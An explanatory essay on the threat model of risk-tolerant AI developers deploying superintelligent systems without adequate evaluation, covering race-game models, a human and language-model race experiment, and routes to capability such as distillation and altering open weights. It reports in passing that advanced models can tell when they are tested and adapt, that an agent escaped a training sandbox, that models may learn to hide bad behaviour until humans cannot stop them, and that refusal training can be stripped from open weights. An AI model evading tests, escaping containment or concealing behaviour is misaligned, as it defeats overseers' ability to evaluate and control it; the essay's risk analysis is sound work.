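# Risk-tolerant developers and the deployment of superintelligent AI without adequate evaluation

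## The threat and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the dangers of AI often use threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. One threat model concerns risk-tolerant developers, meaning companies and state projects that train or deploy very powerful AI models despite risks that would make more cautious developers hold back. The fear is that one of them will eventually deploy an inadequately tested system, that it will behave in a way nobody intended, and that the damage will be too large or too fast to contain.

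The main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. No developer has shown that it has built one. Claims about how an ASI would behave are therefore inferred from theory or from weaker existing models, and they could overstate or understate the danger.

### Six links

The threat runs as a chain:

1. A developer has a reason to accept risk.
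2. It has access to capability, because it can build a very powerful model or can copy, steal or download one.
3. Evaluation is missing, so nobody has sound grounds to judge what the model can do and how it will behave.
4. The developer deploys the model anyway.
5. The model malfunctions.
6. The harm spreads beyond the place where it began, for instance into critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure endangers a society (power, water, health care, finance, communications).

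A disaster of this kind needs all six links, so breaking any one of them would prevent it. If each link had an independent 50 percent chance of holding, all six would hold less than 2 percent of the time. But the links are not independent, so multiplying six separate guesses would probably understate the danger. A developer in a hurry has both a reason to accept risk and less time to test, and a model powerful enough to be worth rushing can also do more damage when it fails.

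Most of the chain is familiar from older industries. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how Boeing, competing with Airbus, rushed a more fuel-efficient aircraft to market with a new automatic stability system. Testing and pilot training were inadequate, and two crashes within months of each other killed 346 people. The direct damage was limited to those two aircraft, and a faulty aeroplane cannot copy itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that an ASI could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do. Nobody can test that expectation yet, and the seriousness of the threat depends a good deal on it.

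### Superintelligence and the models of late 2026

ASI is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that would match or exceed the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Both terms imply breadth. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* gives the example of a calculator, which is better than its owner at arithmetic but not more intelligent. Lately, people who say "superintelligence" do not always mean ASI. President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX adopted the phrase on their earnings calls. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI".

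The best models of late 2026 are very strong in some areas, but people inside the industry still speak of ASI as something to come. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous prize problem in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mukunda (2026) points out in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that only three years earlier the company was calling its models good at grade-school math. The Navier–Stokes result is OpenAI's own claim, and even a sound proof would not demonstrate the breadth that ASI requires. AI agents that write code also play a crucial part in engineering new AI, according to Rendall and colleagues. Still, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, "look ahead to superintelligence" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Altman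 wrote the same day, in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. Many chief executives suggest that AGI, a lower bar than ASI, has already arrived, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

### Controls, evaluation, agents and open weights

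A developer's safety controls are the tests, safeguards, monitoring, containment, security and release limits that it applies to a model. Evaluation is the testing part of these controls. It is adequate only when it gives humans sound grounds to judge what a model can do and how it will behave once deployed. A developer can run many tests and still fall short of this standard. One obstacle is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced current systems can frequently tell when they are in a test and sometimes adapt their actions. Missing evaluation therefore includes both skipping the tests and running them in good faith but drawing the wrong conclusion. People disagree about how much testing an unreleased model needs before its own developer uses it in-house.

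An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using networks, over many steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly its behaviour tends towards a goal, and how wide a range of actions is open to it (its "affordances"). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A system confined to the internet could still do a great deal. Bengio and colleagues point to what human hackers achieve there, and note that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Agency matters to the threat because an agent's errors can take effect while it works, whereas when a model only answers questions, a person usually has to act on a bad answer before it causes harm.

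An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can try to remove its safeguards. A developer that publishes such a model therefore gives the same capability to other developers with very different ideas of what is safe.

### Malfunction and misuse

The chain above is about malfunction, which is harmful behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended, from simple error to the pursuit of unintended goals. It is not about misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm.

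Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system could come to pursue a goal nobody gave it, neither of which requires the system to have anything like malice. In goal misspecification, people state a goal loosely and the system pursues a reading of it that they would have rejected. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and safety testing, but then diverges from what people wanted once it is in use. Misgeneralisation is harder for a developer to deal with because a model with this fault passes its tests.

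Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), the AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the system). A disaster caused by a risk-tolerant developer would typically begin with the race, perhaps involve an organisational failure such as a suppressed warning, and end with an AI that nobody controls. Malicious use is a separate category, but it can overlap with a developer's risk-taking. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes a model with biological skills because it could speed up research and save lives. If a terrorist then uses the model to build a weapon, the harm is misuse, but the team's willingness to take risks made it possible. Bengio and colleagues note that some people would be glad to see superintelligent machines replace humanity. If one of them released a dangerous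 agent on purpose, that would also be misuse, even if no human directed the agent's later acts.

### Three meanings of risk tolerance

A developer that deploys where others hold back may care less about the harm, may believe it less likely, or may have more to lose by waiting. A small inequality keeps these apart. Let p be the probability that the developer gives to a disaster, H the weight it puts on that disaster, and G what it expects to gain by deploying now instead of later, including any losses to rivals that it avoids. It deploys when

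p × H < G

A small H, a small p or a large G can each lead a developer to deploy, and an outsider who sees only the deployment cannot tell which was the reason.

A developer's H may be small because most of the harm would fall on other people, or because its leaders are pursuing a utopia and care little about the risks along the way. A small p is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues write that some people intuitively consider the risks insignificant, and that they know of no compelling argument for this view. They suspect motivated reasoning, since those who build AI have money and self-image at stake. That may well be true of some developers, but a low estimate does not prove bad faith. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large existential risk or that they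 pose none. Honest disagreement is enough to cause trouble. If ten developers estimate the danger of the same kind of system, each with some error, the first to deploy is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate G with invented figures. Military leaders believe that a weapons programme carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that without it they have a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If going ahead removes the danger of defeat entirely, the expected harm is 0.10 × H for going ahead and 0.99 × D for holding back, where D is how bad the leaders consider defeat. They therefore go ahead unless they consider extinction about ten times worse than defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence,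 which brings D close to H, though an outsider might expect a larger gap because extinction would also kill the leaders' own side.

Companies face a milder version of this. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as wanting shared standards so that greater caution does not become a competitive disadvantage. A company has an obvious interest in rules that bind its rivals, which is a reason to partly discount OpenAI's account of its own sacrifice.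 Still, a leading developer (one whose models are at or near the best available) is saying publicly that waiting hurts its competitive position.

The distinction matters because a remedy that works on one developer may have no effect on another. Better evidence of danger can raise p, but it will not deter a developer that already accepts the danger and thinks the gain is worth it. Making developers pay for damage raises H, at least for harms small enough to leave both a developer able to pay and someone to compensate. Rules that restrain all developers at once reduce G.

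### From the minefield to the race

In a 2022 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared the problem to a race through a minefield. Each player hopes to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers. Karnofsky divides developers into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes that at any given time the cautious ones together have the power to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying a dangerous system or by stopping the system from causing a catastrophe. If cautious developers gave up AI, the incautious would probably end up with the stronger systems. The cautious ones therefore have to move fast enough to keep that power and slowly enough not to cause a catastrophe themselves.

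Karnofsky also explains why the market will not favour careful developers over careless ones. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they see, but this may teach the model to hide the behaviour until humans can no longer stop it. Making a model safe enough to sell could therefore take much less work than making it robustly safe, and commercial incentives may reward only the former. Even if safety added just 10 percent to the effort, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers could skip that work.

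His distinction between cautious and incautious developers is less firm than it first appears, as he partly concedes. In theory, a developer should deploy when not deploying is riskier than deploying. But a developer can easily be biased and conclude that its own system is safer than the others and should go first. Such a developer may look exactly like an incautious one from outside.

Developers' temperament matters even less in the category Hendrycks and colleagues call the "AI race", in which competitive pressure leads developers to deploy AI in unsafe ways although this is in nobody's interest. Rigorous safety procedures slow a company down and give less scrupulous rivals an advantage, so even companies that want to take more care are likely to go along in order to survive. Other scholars have built formal models of such races. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a post OpenAI published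 in 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and that the number of actors building it was rapidly increasing. They concluded that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, a conclusion that suited OpenAI because it meant to go on building.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the less cautious a developer is, for instance because of perceived competitive pressure, the greater the risk of loss-of-control accidents. They add that such an accident may become both more likely and more severe as a system's capabilities grow, because a system needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape human control, and further skill to do great damage afterwards. If so, the same carelessness becomes more dangerous with every generation of models. No one has measured the link between caution and accidents, since there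 is no record of superintelligent systems from which to count them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to ascertain, and they rest their case on the precautionary principle, under which a very severe harm of unknown probability is reason enough to evaluate before acting.

Rendall and colleagues extend the argument to rival states, where no common government can impose safety rules. They fear that competition between the United States and China would drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners, but they doubt that the two countries are racing at present. They observe that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach ASI first, and that much of the lobbying behind the American narrative of a race comes from the technology industry. This doubt weakens one reason for accepting risk but does not affect the rest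 of the argument. They also cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

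## Why a developer deploys what others hold back

How much a developer expects to gain by deploying now depends a good deal on what its rivals will do. Economists and philosophers have studied this with mathematical models of AI races, and researchers have since had people and language models play one of these races as a game. In some of the mathematical models, developers that know exactly how dangerous their systems are still release systems they would have held back if they had no rivals.

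### How a narrow lead erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only that team's level of safety affects the outcome, which is success with probability s and disaster with probability 1 − s.

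A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up D. If the leader wins with safety s, the runner-up can expect s × (1 − e). It could instead cut its own safety until its score beats the leader's, which takes a safety level just below s − D, and then expect almost s − D for itself. Overtaking pays if

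s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

A leader that wants to win must therefore keep its safety at or below D/e. Going lower would only raise its risk of disaster, and it never needs more than 1. Its safety is thus the smaller of 1 and D/e, and Armstrong and colleagues report the same result.

When e = 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has a safety of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent. With a lead of 0.6, its safety rises to 0.75 and the probability of disaster falls to 25 percent, even though the leader's temperament and beliefs are the same. If the first leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.1. The leader would then end up with about 0.06, since it gets little out of a rival's success. A 25 percent chance of its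 own success is worth more to it, so it doesn't choose the higher safety.

Only the top two teams matter here, but extra teams make a close race more likely. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more relative to risk-taking. With e = 0.8 and μ = 0.6, their formula gives a 75 percent probability of disaster for two teams and 87.5 percent for five. Raising μ to 4 lowers the probability for two teams to about 19 percent.

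They also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams and the same e and μ = 0.6, the probability of disaster is 62.5 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 75 percent if every team knows every team's capability. In 2013 they thought that AI researchers were close to the case with no information, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Leading developers now publish test scores when they release a model, so the full-information case is probably more realistic now.

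The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose once and cannot wait to learn more, that no government intervenes, and that safety always slows development. *Racing to the Precipice* also gives every team the same payoff of zero in a disaster, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster hits all firms equally. A developer that expected most of the damage to fall on others would have even less reason to hold back.

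### Laggards and disasters that would happen anyway

The leader in that model takes risks to stay ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a lagging state would deploy a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with the case of highly adversarial competitors.

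The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* suggest why hostility would matter so much. A laggard that waits while the leader succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the leader. If it could deploy first, it would do better to gamble whenever its chance of success exceeded 1 − e. It would need a better than 70 percent chance of avoiding disaster at an enmity of 0.3, but only a better than 10 percent chance at 0.9. A state that sees defeat as almost as bad as catastrophe may therefore deploy a system that it knows will probably fail. A weak laggard may not have even a 10 percent chance, though, or may have nothing worth deploying.

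*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner of a race gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would strike all players alike, they deploy early however large the catastrophe is, as though the risk did not exist. This differs from standard economic theory, in which a costly, irreversible step is worth postponing while its outcome is uncertain, and waiting is worth more when the possible mistake is worse.

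A small change to the inequality p × H < G shows how this could happen. In that form, it charges the developer with the whole risk of disaster. But a rival may be about to release something just as dangerous, and then holding back does not make the developer safe. If q is the probability of disaster when it holds back, the developer deploys when

(p − q) × H < G

When q equals p, the left side is zero for any H, so the developer can believe that its system might kill everyone and still see no reason to wait. Two developers that each expect the other to deploy will both deploy, confirming both expectations.

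This argument depends on the developer believing that holding back would change nothing. Two untested systems are usually more dangerous than one, so p will tend to exceed q, and a large enough H should then deter the developer. A developer can also easily be tempted to overestimate q, because believing that the disaster is coming anyway lets it deploy with a clear conscience.

### Three racing developers and a common rule

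*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that developers consider only part of the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three leading developers divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower developer is therefore better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer there.

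The decision to slow down turns on the value of a month. If all three developers delay by a month, the cumulative hazard falls by some amount V. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses ground, so the only cost of the delay is that profits arrive later. Gan puts this cost at 0.25 percent a month, and the industry as a whole should keep slowing down for as long as V is higher than that. A developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard, because the other two carry on. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market, which costs it another 2.5 percent a month. It accepts the delay only if

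V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%

V then has to reach about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule. The results differ accordingly:

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
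| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrative, as Gan says, and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the commercial contest so that the model reproduces that share. The model is therefore not evidence that real developers race this fast. The 69 months is an output, but it depends on all these choices, and the common rule behind it nearly halts capability research.

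Other inputs change the size of the effect more than its direction. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period at full speed is 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84. But when the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers don't settle on spending half of their computing power on research, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent. That figure is not directly comparable, because Gan's probability assumes a full-speed takeoff is already under way and so should be higher. Still, the main scenario is of little use to people who find 75 percent absurd.

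Much also depends on whether more time makes AI safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure, and in the model neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow it. Someone who thinks safety research makes real progress only on more capable models has a reason, unrelated to competition, to doubt the 69-month figure.

A single careful developer does not help much. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Even this slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what developers keep if they lose. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to a modest cut by speeding up. Gan applies the same reasoning to the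 White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that sets no limit on speed.

More safety work also helps less when developers are free to choose their own pace. If all of them raise the share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if they kept their old pace, but safer development makes speed less risky, so they raise capability research to 75 percent of their computing power.

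Open publication does better, at least in the ideal case where every developer publishes all its capability findings at once. No developer can then get ahead of the others by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry, so each weighs all the danger its research adds against the gain. In the model, they slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real publication comes late, that companies keep some of their research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read what the companies publish.

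This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that shared information is dangerous, because the two models differ in what is shared. Their teams learn only how capable their rivals are, and two teams that learn they are equally capable can each still win by cutting safety. Gan's developers share the capability itself, so a developer that hurries also advances the others.

Economists disagree about how far danger restrains a race. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but do not race if it is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that no catastrophe is large enough to deter racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities also make it harder for the firms to keep a slow pace, but in *Racing to the Precipice*, ignorance of capabilities makes the race safer. These results depend on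 what each side can see and whether it can respond, so no single model is enough to base a policy on.

### What people did in a race experiment

None of this shows how people behave. The experiments build on a game that The Anh Han and co-authors introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers race over multiple rounds and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe development carries a risk only for the player who chooses it, so this game has no shared catastrophe.

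Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked them to run rival companies. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The players also earned something in each round:

| Own choice | If the rival plays Safe | If the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
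| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing Unsafe paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of the setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

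In a nine-round race, a small risk can be tempting. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once and the other never does, the first wins outright and gets 110.4 units, barring a setback. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10 percent risk, so the player can expect about 99 units on average.

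Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but the rates were almost identical. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people in that group played Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time compared with 56 percent in each of the other two groups.

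The more interesting results came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.3 times as high in the simpler regressions. This is the firmest finding, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered.

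The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the full regressions, however, the effect applies when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is significant in only one of the two versions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). The result is consistent with older experiments on contests. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize, although the effect varied with the rules.

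All pairs in the experiment competed under the same rules, and there was no comparison group that developed the technology without a rival, so the results cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so it is hard to identify causes. Participants risked a couple of pounds, which is very different from the position of a chief executive who has a board and lawyers and could lose a company. The experiment mainly gives some support to the idea that risk-taking spreads between rivals, including those who show no special taste for gambling.

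Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs that simulation. In its main setting, players choose Unsafe about 99 percent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. Real people responded far less to the change in risk. The simulation comes closer to their behaviour only if its players choose with a lot of randomness.

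### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe play was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent, but they differed from one another far more than separate runs of the same model did.

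Models with similar averages could also play differently. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent, whereas people played much the same at 60 percent as at 90. As with people, the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's move was its rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was. In races with three to five players, the two models that Pham and colleagues tested did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players grew.

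A sentence in the prompt affected the models' play more than most features of the game did. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, the appetite for risk they showed before the race made almost no difference. If a company ever let a model advise it on when to deploy, the wording of the model's instructions could greatly affect that advice.

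It is unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this with a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the game's next state only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison may well do better. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. A choice labelled "Unsafe" in a game also does not show whether a model is safe to use.

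### Whether reckless developers stay competitive

A common objection is that the market will stop reckless developers. A company that is sloppy about safety is probably sloppy about everything else, so it will never catch up with the leading developers. If it does, its customers will leave after the first serious accident.

Some careless companies are surely incompetent. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is far enough behind cannot win even if it abandons all precautions, and taking risks helps less the more skill matters. But when all teams know each other's capabilities, the team that takes the disastrous risk is always the most capable one, which lowers its safety because another team is close behind. The objection that careless developers are too incompetent to win therefore applies to a weak developer that is reckless by nature, but much less to a strong one that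 competition has made reckless.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that being good at making AI models powerful does not make a developer good at making them safe. In their view, developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them part by part, so a company can build a very capable system without understanding how it works. They also argue that with present methods even the most careful developer would fail, which would make the difference between careful and reckless developers rather small. Many researchers consider this too pessimistic, but one can accept the point about competence without accepting that everyone would die.

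The argument about customers is stronger, because safety sometimes makes a product better. A model that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files is hard to sell. In a LessWrong discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, under the heading *ai arms race*, a reader suggested that teams will need to be safe in at least some respects if their AI is to work in the real world. This is only a forum comment, but the paper's model does leave out this possibility. In the model, every precaution slows development and none improves the AI.

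Competition rewards safety against ordinary accidents because they happen often enough for people to notice. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake once in every 100,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that is a hundred mistakes a day, and customers can soon tell which developer has the lower rate. Now suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard, which adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. It has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Its product reaches the market sooner, and unless a catastrophe happens, its record looks as good as a careful rival's, so customers cannot reward the rival for being safer.

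Punishing a developer afterwards does little to prevent the worst outcomes. Customers can abandon an aircraft maker after a crash because most of them were not on the plane, but an AI catastrophe could leave no customers to abandon the developer. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so its owners have no more financial reason to prevent an accident that ruins a country than one that ruins only the company. Karnofsky's worry therefore still applies: the market may reward only enough safety to sell a model.

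Some developers do not answer to customers. A state project may have none, and buyers have no say over a model that a company uses only in-house. A reckless company may also go bankrupt too late to prevent harm, for example a year after it has deployed a dangerous system. By the unilateralist's curse, the first developer to deploy may well be the one that most underestimated the danger.

Whether smaller accidents would come first remains in dispute. If dangerous systems usually fail in minor, visible ways before they fail badly, customers, insurers and developers would have time to react, and a reckless company might face consequences before it did irreparable damage. But a model that has learned the wrong goal and behaves well until it is in use would give no such warning, and its developer would look responsible until the model malfunctioned.

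## How risk-tolerant developers obtain dangerous capabilities

A risk-tolerant developer at the frontier can build a dangerous model itself. A developer further behind can train its own model once training becomes cheap enough, train one on the outputs of a stronger model, alter a published model, or steal a model. It can also combine these methods, for example by downloading a published model and training it on a stronger model's answers.

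### Independent training

To train a powerful model from scratch, a developer needs chips, data and people who can run a large training job. The number of chips matters less as time passes, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. Suppose that the computing power a fixed ability requires falls by a factor of r each year, and that the price of computing power stays the same. A training run that costs C today will then cost

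C / rᵗ

after t years. Take a run that costs $100 million. If r is 3, the same ability costs about $11 million after two years and $3.7 million after three. If r is 6, it costs about $2.8 million after two years and less than half a million after three. The price falls to a tenth in about 25 months at the slower rate and in about 15 months at the faster one.

Nobody knows r precisely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how much computing power was used to train many models and scores them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scores 133. It scored higher with less than a sixth of the computing power, so for this pair r was at least 2.8. Other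 pairs give implausible results. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of DeepSeek-R1 released three months later both score 142, but DeepSeek used about an eighth of the computing power. At that rate, the computing power needed to reach a given score would fall several thousandfold in a year. Comparing two models mixes progress in algorithms with differences between the companies, and Epoch's figures are estimates.

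The uncertainty grows with each year of the forecast. After two years, the $100 million run costs $25 million if r is 2 and $1 million if r is 10.

Several obstacles slow this route. A developer must pay for salaries, experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. Leading developers keep some of their methods private, so a developer that is behind may have to rediscover them. That developer also needs hardware to run the model, although this obstacle is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best available performance within a year or less.

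The calculation covers an ability that somebody has already reached, and the best models keep improving, so a developer that is behind may never catch up by this route. But the threat depends more on whether the level it has reached is dangerous than on whether it is behind. Once a level of ability is dangerous, more developers can reach it each year, including the least careful ones.

### Distillation

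Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model (the "teacher") many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar ones. This saves work because imitating a good solution to a hard problem is usually much easier than finding one.

To distil a model, a developer needs access to that model (the teacher) and a model of its own (the student) that is good enough to learn from the teacher's answers. It can often get access by signing up as a customer. The teacher's owner can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or offering its best models only to customers it trusts. A company that keeps its strongest model in-house prevents outsiders from distilling it, because they never see its outputs.

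People disagree about how much ability the student model gains. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Both could be partly right, since a student model that has seen many answers on one subject may do very well there and poorly on subjects its developer did not ask about.

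Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a developer distilled another company's model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. A headline in The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall, but a developer with fewer chips would probably fall short on the hardest tasks whether or not it had used distillation.

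A developer that distils another developer's model can acquire much of its skill without sound grounds to trust the result. The original developer may have spent months learning how the teacher model behaves, but that safety testing does not cover the student, which is a different model with faults of its own.

### Altering open weights

The cheapest way to obtain dangerous capabilities is to download an open-weight model and modify it. The developer needs the model's files, hardware to run them, and some skill in further training. The developer can add tools that turn the model into an agent, train it on new material, or remove its tendency to refuse requests. The model's original developer has not tested any of the resulting systems.

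AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still does so after publication, but people with the weights can often easily reverse that training. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed it in GLM-5.3 and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

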